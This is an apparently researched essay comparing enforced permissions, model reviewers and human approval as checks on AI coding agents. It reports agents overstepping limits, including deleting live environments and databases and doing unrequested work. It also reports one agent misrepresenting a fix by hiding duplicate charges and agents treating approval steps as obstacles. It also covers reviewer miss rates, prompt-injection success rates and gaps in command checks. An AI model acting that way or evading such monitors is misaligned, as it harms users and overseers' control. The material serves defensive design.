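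Moving from A to B gives the system more power to act. Moving from B to C leaves that power the same but requires two principals to use it. Chen and colleagues measure the two changes separately. Let X be the full list of outcomes, R the outcomes that a given configuration can bring about, and m(x) the size of the smallest coalition that can bring about outcome x. Then:

System Authority: v = |R| / |X|

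Authority Separation: m̄ = (sum of m(x) over every x in R) / |R|

If compensation is the only outcome on the list, system A has v = 0 and an undefined m̄. System B has v = 1 and m̄ = 1, and system C has v = 1 and m̄ = 2.

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes. OpenAI's Codex has one mode that asks the user for approval and another that sends the same requests to a reviewing model. In either mode, it can bring about 597 of the outcomes, 318 on its own and 279 only with approval from the user or the reviewing model, depending on the mode. The mean number of parties needed per achievable outcome is therefore (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.467.

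Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes, for a total of 599, but it lets the agent bring about every one of them alone, so the mean number of parties needed falls to 1. The main effect of turning it on is that the user gives up a veto over 279 kinds of action.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a Plan mode that blocks its ordinary file-editing tool but leaves the agent its shell, which can also change files. The mode is therefore not read-only, though an engineer might reasonably assume it is. Chen and colleagues found that, because of the shell, Plan and the normal Build mode could produce the same 537 outcomes, all of them with one principal. Google's Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, but it removes the shell, which cuts the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

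The same method can measure how adding agents affects authority. Chen and colleagues score a principal 1 for each outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute, then average the scores over all 599 outcomes. In the mode that asks the user, the Codex agent scores (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. Every helper it starts also scores 0.764, and the original agent's score doesn't fall. Starting helpers therefore replicates the agent's authority and increases the number of principals that can act alone. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look around the code, also has the same score as the main agent. Adding an agent separates authority only when that agent's agreement becomes necessary, as in system C.

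This gives the payment service team a better test than the table of powers in the first section. The table has "no" in the coding agent's approval column, but that is true in practice only if the agent has no other route to a release. The team should look for the smallest group that can get new code to customers, counting every helper, shell and stored credential.

Chen and colleagues also found gaps in the checks that Codex and OpenCode apply to individual commands, and reported them privately in September 2026. In Codex, an agent that got past the check still needed a reviewer's approval to delete files outside its project folder, because the sandbox blocked the deletion. OpenCode doesn't sandbox shell commands, so an agent that got past its check could delete such files without approval. Anthropic similarly warns Claude Code users that a rule matching the text of a command catches the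 form the model usually writes but is not a security boundary, and that users who need firm limits on files or network access should use the sandbox. Together with Jing's results, this is good evidence for a narrower version of the camp's claim, that code outside the model protects much better when it controls the resource itself than when it only inspects requests.

These measurements describe particular versions of products that change often. They cover what could happen, not how likely or harmful it is, and they count a careless reviewer the same as a careful one. Any route that Chen and colleagues missed could only reduce the number of principals an outcome needs, so the true separation for any measured outcome may be weaker than they report.

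### Permissions that only narrow

One way to stop an agent from gaining power through its helpers is to limit what it can pass on. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system of the same name that does this. The system is a runtime, the program in which the agents run, and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. A human gives the first agent a grant, which lists its permissions. When that agent starts a helper, it requests a grant for the helper, and L3M refuses the request if it exceeds the agent's own grant in any respect. The agent also lends the helper model calls from its own budget. A coding agent without permission to release code therefore can't create a helper that has it.

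At startup, L3M turns the grant into tokens, one for each permission. Every operation on a file, a network connection or another program requires the matching token, and the model sees only the tools that its tokens cover. Eisenach and colleagues proved in Lean that a helper's grant never exceeds its parent's at creation. The proof over a whole tree of agents is weaker, since it doesn't extend past a grant that a human later changes by hand. It also doesn't cover cooperation between two agents with separate grants. An agent can still replicate itself, because a helper may receive all of its parent's permissions.

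L3M uses a hash for human approval, much as Jing does. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building software, but only a human can approve it. L3M stores a hash of the contents the human read, including the scripts that the file calls. Any later edit changes the hash, and L3M won't run the file until a human approves it again. In a related pattern, one agent writes and compiles the code but can't run the result, and a second agent runs it but can't change it.

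Most actions need no approval. L3M uses a tool's permissions to determine whether the runtime can undo the tool's effects. For example, file edits go ahead without review because L3M saves the old contents first. Actions that can't be undone need review unless a token has already limited their reach. A push of code to another server can't be undone, but it skips review because a human has named the permitted servers. That exception would be a poor default for the payment service if it released code by pushing to a named server. L3M also has a stricter setting that requires review of every call.

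Eisenach and colleagues measured the overhead of review on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. A second model reviewed only shell commands, with a human as the last resort if the two models still disagreed. Each reviewed command took about 2.6 extra model calls and a median of 8.6 extra seconds. A whole attempt used roughly 85 percent more model calls and 50 percent more tokens. The share of tasks solved within three attempts was 41.7 percent without review. With review, it was 40.5 percent if unresolved disagreements counted as approvals and 43.2 percent if they counted as rejections. These differences are too small to be meaningful with so few tasks. Disagreements that would have gone to a human made up 2.4 percent of reviewed commands.

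Taking the shell away reduced the share of tasks the agent solved much more than reviewing its shell use did. With only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, the agent solved 27.0 percent of the tasks. Claude Code with its permission checks switched off solved 59.5 percent, but that comparison is less informative because L3M trailed it even with a shell and no review. Eisenach and colleagues attribute that gap to not yet having tuned their system.

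### The same rules as everyday settings

Most teams already have versions of these controls on GitHub, where they predate coding agents. A protected branch accepts a change only if it meets conditions set by an administrator, such as two approving reviews or a passing test run. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that GitHub records the diff, the exact set of changed lines, when a reviewer approves it. If a team turns on the relevant option, any change to the diff cancels the approval, even one caused by another pull request merging into the main branch in the meantime. This is a common equivalent of Jing's hash, although it covers what enters the branch and not what later runs on the live service.

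A team can also use a file named CODEOWNERS to assign people or teams to parts of the code, and require an owner's approval for any change to those parts. GitHub reads the version of this file on the branch that the change would join (*About code owners*), so a coding agent can't choose its own reviewer by editing the list in its pull request. Approval from any one of the listed owners is enough, but a newer GitHub rule can require more, such as two approvals from the security team for any change to the login code (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). If a team lets Copilot's approvals count, it can also choose which files Copilot may approve.

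Some files need an owner more than others. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* asks reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that contains automated workflows, because those workflows may have access to secrets. This is only a request, but naming an owner for the folder and requiring their approval for changes makes the owner's review a rule.

Releases are controlled separately, through deployment environments, which represent destinations such as the live service. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, and a deployment waits until one of them approves. Until then, the job can't access the environment's secrets, including the deployment key, so it can't deploy without approval. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) records that before October 2023, a listed reviewer could approve a deployment they had started.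 GitHub then added a setting that prevents this, but an administrator has to turn it on.

Several other safeguards are also optional, and without them the control is weaker than it looks.

| Setting | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Cancel approvals when the diff changes | Someone adds code after the review, and the old approval still counts |
| Accept a test result only from a named app | Anyone with write access can mark the test as passed |
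| Restrict who may dismiss a review | Anyone with write access can dismiss a blocking review when the reviewer is unavailable |
| Give the CODEOWNERS file its own owner | Changing the list of owners needs no owner's approval |
| Prevent self-review of deployments | A listed reviewer starts a deployment and also approves it |
| Disallow bypassing the rules | Administrators can skip them |

The last row is easy to overlook. GitHub exempts administrators from branch rules by default and lets them force a deployment. If an engineer with administrator rights runs the coding agent under their own account, the agent may inherit the exemption. GitHub also counts a required test as satisfied when it reports the test as skipped, so a mistake in the conditions that decide when a test runs can let an untested change through without anyone noticing.

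### What nobody managed to specify

The main objection to this camp is that code can enforce only what someone has specified. Jing concedes that a deterministic gate is limited to structure that its designers can enumerate. The coding agent that hid duplicate entries in the order history without fixing the double charge satisfied every rule. It had permission to propose the change, the tests passed, the diff matched the approval, and the deployment used a current token.

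Adding more rules helps only up to a point. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover what an action can affect, not whether the agent should have taken it, and that nothing in L3M shows that a code change is correct. The human who writes the first grant can also make a mistake. If they give one agent both private source code and unrestricted network access, L3M will enforce the grant as written. A rule can also forbid too much, as with the six harmless tasks that Jing's system refused.

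Defenders can reply that enforcement is meant to limit the damage when somebody's judgement fails, and that this requires no definition of a good fix. Eisenach and colleagues give an example that suits the triage agent. An ordinary program passes a web page that anyone can edit, such as a bug report, to a fresh model that has no permissions. The program asks one question and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as an answer. Hidden instructions in the report may take over that model completely, but they can only change which of the three words reaches the triage agent. That is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence per question, provided that delays and failures reveal nothing more. The answer may still be wrong, but this limit doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing what the malicious text would look like.

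Judgement and enforcement can also work together. A team can let a person or a second model decide the questions it can't reduce to rules, and use code to make sure that somebody asks those questions and that a refusal stops the release. Jing recommends such a combination but didn't test one.

This reply makes a convincing case for enforced rules, and the experiments support it, especially where the code directly controls files, credentials and network access. It doesn't show that such rules are enough. A gate doesn't verify the facts it receives, and a test run catches only the faults its tests check for. In the double-charge case, code can block the fix until a different principal approves it, but catching the mistake depends on how well that principal reviews the change.

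## The case for letting a second model block the first

The coding agent that hid duplicate entries in the order history broke none of the payment service's rules. But anyone who read the customer's complaint next to the change would probably have noticed the problem, because the complaint was about money and the change only affected a display. The second camp wants a language model to make that comparison on every change, and to block the release if it rejects the change.

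The argument begins with faults that are hard to write rules against. A ban on deleting tests stops agents from removing tests that are merely inconvenient, but it also stops them from removing tests for features that no longer exist. A limit on the number of files a fix may touch will block a sound fix that renames a function everywhere and allow a harmful one that changes a single line. Checking whether a change stays within the request means interpreting the request, which customers and engineers write in ordinary language. A person or a model has to read both the request and the change, and agents now write changes faster than people can read them carefully.

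The second model's refusal has to be binding because the first model may ignore advice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a reviewer they built for OpenAI's Codex. They point out that the main agent's job is to finish the user's task, so it tends to treat an approval step as something to get past. Under that pressure, an agent told that its fix misses the point can carry on anyway unless code enforces the veto.

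A checker that can only refuse changes can't make a pipeline less strict. If it wrongly approves a change, the change still has to pass every other gate, and if it wrongly refuses one, the result is a retry or a delay. This is the best argument for letting a second model block the first, but it holds only while the team keeps the other gates. A team that stops reading changes because a model has read them has replaced its own review with the model's.

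### Spotify's judge

Spotify let a second model veto the work of its coding agent, Honk, but later removed the veto. Honk makes the same kind of change across thousands of software components, such as moving them all to a newer version of a library. Scripts had made these changes quickly for about 70 percent of the components but struggled with the unusual ones.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (December 2025) ranks three ways Honk can fail. If Honk produces no pull request, someone may have to make the change by hand, which is a minor annoyance. A pull request that fails its automated tests is worse, because an engineer has to decide whether to rescue half-broken code. The most serious failure is a change that passes the tests but is still wrong, because reviewers can easily miss it among thousands of other changes.

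Spotify first relied on verifiers, ordinary programs that format, build and test the code. Honk could call them but couldn't see how they worked. The verifiers didn't stop Honk from doing extra work, such as restructuring code nobody had asked it to touch or switching off unreliable tests. Spotify therefore added a judge, a second model that ran after the verifiers and compared the diff with the original prompt.

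Spotify's judge vetoed about a quarter of several thousand Honk sessions. Honk corrected its work in about half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight with an unresolved veto. The most common reason for a veto was that Honk had done work the prompt didn't ask for. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so it couldn't tell how many vetoes were right.

Human reviewers also helped improve the judge. ZenML's *Autonomous Codebase Migration at Scale Using LLM-Powered Agents*, a summary of an earlier Spotify talk, describes generated code that opened a new pool of network connections on every call, which could have brought down other systems at scale. When reviewers saw a pattern in such faults, they could add it to the judge's prompt.

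By March 2026 the judge was gone. Two Spotify engineers discussed its removal in *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Kelly-Fenton and Mitic, 2026), a talk at the QCon London software conference, and published accounts differ on the reason:

- InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that the team found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes. As models improved, the team removed it and relied on verification steps written into the prompt.
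- ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers the same talk, doesn't mention rigidity. In this version, better models had turned the judge into unnecessary overhead.
- ZenML's *Scaling AI-Driven Code Automation and Engineering Productivity at Spotify* (2026) gives the judge much more credit. It had raised Honk's success rate from 20–30 percent to about 80 percent, and became redundant with the models released in late 2025.

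Spotify's December article presents the judge as necessary and attributes most vetoes to Honk's overreach, whereas InfoQ puts at least some of the blame on the judge. Both could be right, since nobody had measured how often the judge was wrong. Oddly, the models that made the judge redundant came out at about the same time as the article that recommended it.

The rise to 80 percent is harder to reconcile with the December figures. In those figures, the judge vetoes a quarter of sessions and half of those recover, which adds about 12 successes per 100 sessions. The reported rise is at least 50 per 100. It may describe an earlier version of Honk that failed more often, or include other improvements from the same period.

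Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (June 2026) doesn't mention a judge. It credits automated builds on several operating systems and a linter, which flags code that breaks the company's conventions. Both are the kind of deterministic gate the first camp favours.

Spotify's experience is good evidence that a judge can become unnecessary for well-specified migrations with strong automated tests, but weaker evidence about vague bug reports from customers. By moving the judge's checks into Honk's prompt, Spotify also turned a veto back into a request, the arrangement that did badly in Jing's tests. Spotify evidently considers the newer models reliable enough for this, but none of these accounts compares error rates before and after the judge was removed.

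### What the checker reads

Spotify's judge read only the request and the diff. This takes little compute and hides the coding agent's justifications from the judge, but the judge can miss a change that breaks something elsewhere in the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) let a GPT-5 reviewer explore the whole repository and run code. In human ratings of its comments on open-source projects, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than a reviewer with only the diff. At the payment service, a reviewer with this access could discover that the function the agent had changed only draws the order history page.

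Showing the checker the maker's reasoning is riskier. It may explain an edit that looks strange, but it may also lead the checker to accept a bad one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that approves or blocks actions, such as shell commands, before they run. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the rest of the agent's text and all tool output, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

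When Anthropic's engineers restored the agent's messages and the tool output to the reviewer's input, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had explicitly requested.

OpenAI's Codex reviewer sees more than Anthropic's reviewer does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically also sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, and can run read-only checks, but doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra material can help when, for example, a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123. Codex's reviewer can look up where the number came from, whereas Anthropic accepts that its own reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the number or invented it. But Codex's reviewer also has to read more text that an attacker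 could have written.

### What happens around a refusal

Most designs start with the checks that take the least compute. Spotify checked that code built before passing it to its judge. Claude Code's reviewer follows the same principle in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first has flagged, and Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

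Adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions that the reviewer wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But it also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

A checker could also repair the faults it finds, which would often be quicker than sending the work back, but somebody else would then have to judge the repair. Codex and Claude Code instead return the refusal to the agent with a reason. This seems to work fairly well. Trębacz and colleagues found that, inside OpenAI, Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

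Retries weaken a veto, because each one gives a bad change another chance to pass. Suppose a checker misses 30 percent of faults and judges each submission independently. If the coding agent submits the same faulty fix four times, the chance that at least one submission passes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. A real checker's verdicts on the same text aren't fully independent, but Jing's experiments showed that they can vary a good deal from run to run. A team can reduce the problem by storing a hash of each rejected change and refusing to judge identical contents again. It should also limit retries.

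Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available, it fails closed by ending the process. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews in that turn.

Somebody must also be able to overrule a checker that is wrong. A Codex user can approve one more attempt at a denied action. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer still examines it and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The reviewer should never approve these, even at the user's request, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.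 The payment service could likewise let the engineer on duty overrule the review agent for one exact diff, with the reason recorded in the log.

### How well the built-in reviewers work

In April 2026, OpenAI released a reviewer for Codex that rules only on requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of which stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

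The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overreaching actions in artificial test cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers could still mislead it into approving commands, and that an agent hiding its intentions might write a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

Claude Code's auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. Its published miss rates vary greatly depending on the test.

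| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Dangerous or overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases from Anthropic's staff | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer | 7% |
| An outside stress test with 142 overreaching actions | 81.0% |

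Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate the honest number, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a deliberately hard experiment. Targets that the agent was allowed to touch were placed next to similar ones that it wasn't. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 overreaching actions and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Some actions never reached the reviewer because Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without review, but auto mode still missed 70.3 percent of the overreaching actions that should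 have reached it. A single miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how a reviewer will perform on a team's own work, particularly where permission is ambiguous.

Anthropic also paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to plant malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of that result. The Codex figures are better evidence for the value of a reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and no reviewer, and 5.83 percent of the time with Codex's sandbox and reviewer, which together cut the success rate by more than two thirds.

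Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists an optional checker called Conseca, off by default, that uses a model to write security policies for the agent's tools based on the user's prompt, and to enforce them. For the double-charge fix, such a policy might allow edits to the payment code and test runs but forbid sending email. In an earlier research prototype of Conseca, a model wrote the policy and plain code enforced it. That design combines the two camps' ideas, since code applies a rule that no engineer had to think of beforehand, but the code will also apply a badly written rule.

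Codex's and Claude Code's action reviewers would probably have missed the fix that hid the duplicate entries. The coding agent only edited files in its own project, and neither tool sends such edits to its reviewer. A pipeline that relies on these reviewers still needs a judge like Spotify's to check the finished change.

OpenAI has a separate code reviewer for finished changes, but it comments and doesn't block. Trębacz and colleagues report that it comments on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent, and that 46 percent of those comments lead to a change in the code. They deliberately let it miss some real bugs in order to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want each comment to be worth its cost:

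value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The same reviewer can be useful as a commenter and harmful with a veto. Suppose its objections are right 60 percent of the time, a correct one saves two hours of repair work, and someone needs ten minutes to check each one. If the reviewer can only comment and a false alarm wastes another five minutes, the average objection saves 0.6 × 120 − 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 60 minutes. If it has a veto and a false alarm holds up an urgent fix for four hours, the average objection loses 34 minutes (0.6 × 120 − 10 − 0.4 × 240 = −34). A veto can still be worthwhile if people would have ignored many of the correct comments, but a reviewer needs to be right more often to justify a veto than to justify commenting.

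### Three checkers

If a team adds more checkers, it has to decide how many must approve a change. Suppose three checkers each miss 30 percent of faults and wrongly block 10 percent of good changes, and that their errors are independent.

If all three checkers must approve, a faulty change passes only when all three miss the fault, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of the time. A single objection is then enough to block a change, so they block 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent of good changes. If two approvals are enough, a faulty change passes when at least two checkers miss the fault, which happens 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6 percent of the time. Blocking a change then takes at least two objections, so the checkers block only 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent of good changes.

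The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 changes, of which 200 are faulty.

| Rule | Faults that pass | Good changes blocked | Faulty changes released, of 200 | Good changes blocked, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30% | 10% | 60 | 80 |
| All three must approve | 2.7% | 27.1% | 5 | 217 |
| Two of three must approve | 21.6% | 2.8% | 43 | 22 |

The majority rule releases fewer faulty changes and blocks fewer good ones than a single checker, but it still releases 43 faulty changes. Requiring unanimity cuts that to about 5 but blocks 217 good changes. That delay may be worthwhile for code that moves customers' money, but it almost certainly isn't for the wording of a help page.

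These figures are the best case, because models often miss the same faults. If the three checkers always made the same mistakes, they would do no better than a single checker under either rule.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that analyses companies' finances. A planning agent first writes down what a successful result must contain, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run the code. Critics compare the work with the criteria and must approve it unanimously, so any one of them can veto it. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents that write the code, to make shared mistakes less likely.

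A veto sends the work back to the agents that produced it, and they try again under the same plan. If they keep failing, the system prompts the user to help replan. It also refers the work to a person when critics reject it for conflicting reasons, and does so immediately when the work violates a policy.

In one task, the system had to match nine invoices against a company's recorded expenses. The code that read the healthcare invoices ran without an error but left out the invoice numbers, which an auditor would need later. The code critic rejected it until the fourth attempt, whereas an ordinary program would have continued with the numbers missing.

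Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report on 522 sessions with real users:

- 130 sessions passed the critics on the first attempt.
- 392 needed at least one retry. A critic for code and a critic for charts accounted for 344 successful recoveries, or 87.8 percent.
- Of the remaining 48, a final critic that looked at the whole output rescued 7, or 14.6 percent.
- Users rejected the last 41, or 7.9 percent of all sessions.

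Vijayaraghavan and colleagues treat all 392 sessions as containing errors, but they couldn't measure how often a critic rejected good work. They argue that wrongly rejected work will be approved in a later round. That may be true, but each round also gives faulty work another chance to be approved. A user's acceptance doesn't prove that an answer was correct either, since the user may have missed the error too. The figures therefore show only that 351 of the 392 retried sessions, or 89.5 percent, ended without the user rejecting the result.

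The retries took 38.6 percent of the credits customers spent on the 392 sessions, adding about 63 percent to the cost of the first attempts. The difficult sessions, those with six or more extra rounds, made up 28 percent of the group and used 68 percent of the retry credits.

The team also compared its system with a single agent on the invoice task. The single agent found the correct discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials, and the full system in 18 of 20. In five trials where the single agent had been right, they asked it to verify its answer, and it switched to a wrong answer in three. These samples are small, and the full system differed from the single agent in many ways besides its critics, so the comparison can't show how much the vetoes contributed.

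The critics never contradicted each other in the 522 sessions, because each judged a different aspect of the work. The unanimity rule therefore combined separate inspections, whereas the three checkers in the table all answer the same question. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues recommend adding a critic only when it covers a new kind of fault. They estimate that another critic as effective as the last would have rescued only 6 of the 41 sessions that users rejected. Most of those 41 sessions failed because no critic had the necessary information, such as what the user had meant by an ambiguous request.

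## The case for human approval, and when to wake someone

The users who rejected those 41 sessions knew what they had wanted, which no critic could look up. The third camp therefore wants a named person to approve every consequential change, however many tests and model reviews it has already passed.

Some of what that person knows isn't written down. The engineer on duty at the payment service may have heard over lunch that the finance team is closing the month's accounts tonight, or may remember that a partner bank still reads a field that looks unused. The team can write such facts down for its agents, and probably should, but nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter.

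Human approval also makes someone accountable for the result. If the double-charge fix goes wrong, customers and perhaps a regulator will ask who decided to release it and why. A model can produce an explanation, but it has no job to lose and can't pay compensation. A person who expects those questions has a reason to review the fix closely. Supporters want one named approver rather than a group, because five people who share an approval can each assume that another has read the change.

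The case for human approval is strongest where nobody can undo the harm. A team can usually withdraw a bad release, but it can't recall a leaked key and may not recover a deleted database. Noticing such a mistake quickly helps little, so a useful check has to happen before the action.

### Incidents behind the demand

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them. According to The Decoder's summary, those engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

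Amazon disputed the story in February 2026. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage entirely false.

The two accounts of the December outage differ mainly over what caused it. Amazon's diagnosis supports the first camp, since a correctly configured role would presumably have blocked the deletion even if Kiro attempted it. But Amazon responded in part by requiring peer review for production access, which adds a check by a second person.

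People also often cite a later Amazon rule, but the evidence for it is poor. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. The Financial Times then described an email about new safeguards from a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the safeguards included sign-off by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing this requirement. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, so a person already stood between the AI and the live system.

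A better-documented case comes from Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what exists in a state file. A small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real (Fortune, 2026). Once Claude Code had the state file, it ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which covered both sites. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how this wiped the platform's live infrastructure.

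The command deleted 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon support helped restore the data within about a day. Tom's Hardware lists safeguards from Grigorev's account, including regular tests of restoring the database and protection against deletion, neither of which adds an approver.

In a similar incident in April 2026, an agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a software company. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the company's hosting provider, Railway, let a single call erase a storage volume and the backups on it without confirmation. PocketOS had to start rebuilding its data by hand.

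Narrower permissions or separate backups would probably have prevented or contained all three losses, so the incidents don't prove that a human approver was needed. They support a more limited case for approval. Engineers sometimes need to delete and rebuild an environment, and the permission that lets them do this also allows mistaken deletions, so somebody has to judge whether each deletion is appropriate. An approval request would have helped Grigorev only if it had shown that the command included the live database.

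### Only a person may sign

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires anyone who submits a change to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to review all the AI-generated code in it, check that it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it. Each change also carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies having the right to submit the code. AI agents must not add that line, because only humans can legally make the certification. An assistant that finds a bug may write and test a fix, but it must leave the result for a person to review and must never send anything itself.

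The rule came out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, where Sasha Levin pushed for a written position. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable and did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions. Levin promised to put something in writing but did not commit to enforcing it. The document appeared with Linux 7.0.

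Enforcement would be difficult anyway, since a sign-off is a line of text that an agent can type as easily as a person. The sign-off also establishes who is responsible for the code but not whether it works, so the kernel still depends on maintainers to check that by reading the change afterwards. A company can enforce human approval more easily, because it can require the approver to log in and make sure that no agent holds the approver's credentials.

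### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see. This figure alone says little about whether users catch bad requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if that share were harmless. Testing whether they do requires requests already known to be bad.

In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded what the tester did. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 that the model missed, so having the testers review what the model let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

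The testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative. An engineer guarding the company's live database would surely do better, but the study can't show how much better.

Testers also became less likely to stop dangerous commands as a session went on, stopping about 17 percent early in the session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

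Surveys of working developers suggest that the problem isn't confined to paid testers:

- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.
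- Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, put questions about permissions to 107 practitioners. Just under half believed that they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent approved by default, and a third had grown less careful over time.

Neither sample represents developers in general, and people tend to flatter themselves when they describe their own habits. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often each person had used agents.

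An experiment with people outside the software industry had a more encouraging result. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who ruled on every action allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions and 40.3 percent of the extra ones, so they stopped more than half of the overreach. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, and 12 of the 34 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

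Yan's participants stopped far more than Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 decisions to make, and each request described its consequence in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which of these differences mattered.

Cutting the number of requests may not be enough. A second group of Yan's participants first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received 10.9 requests on average, yet they approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions put to them. The comparison is loose, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. Participants also chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the rules decided nothing in advance. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they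 had already dealt with the risk.

### Asking about the plan

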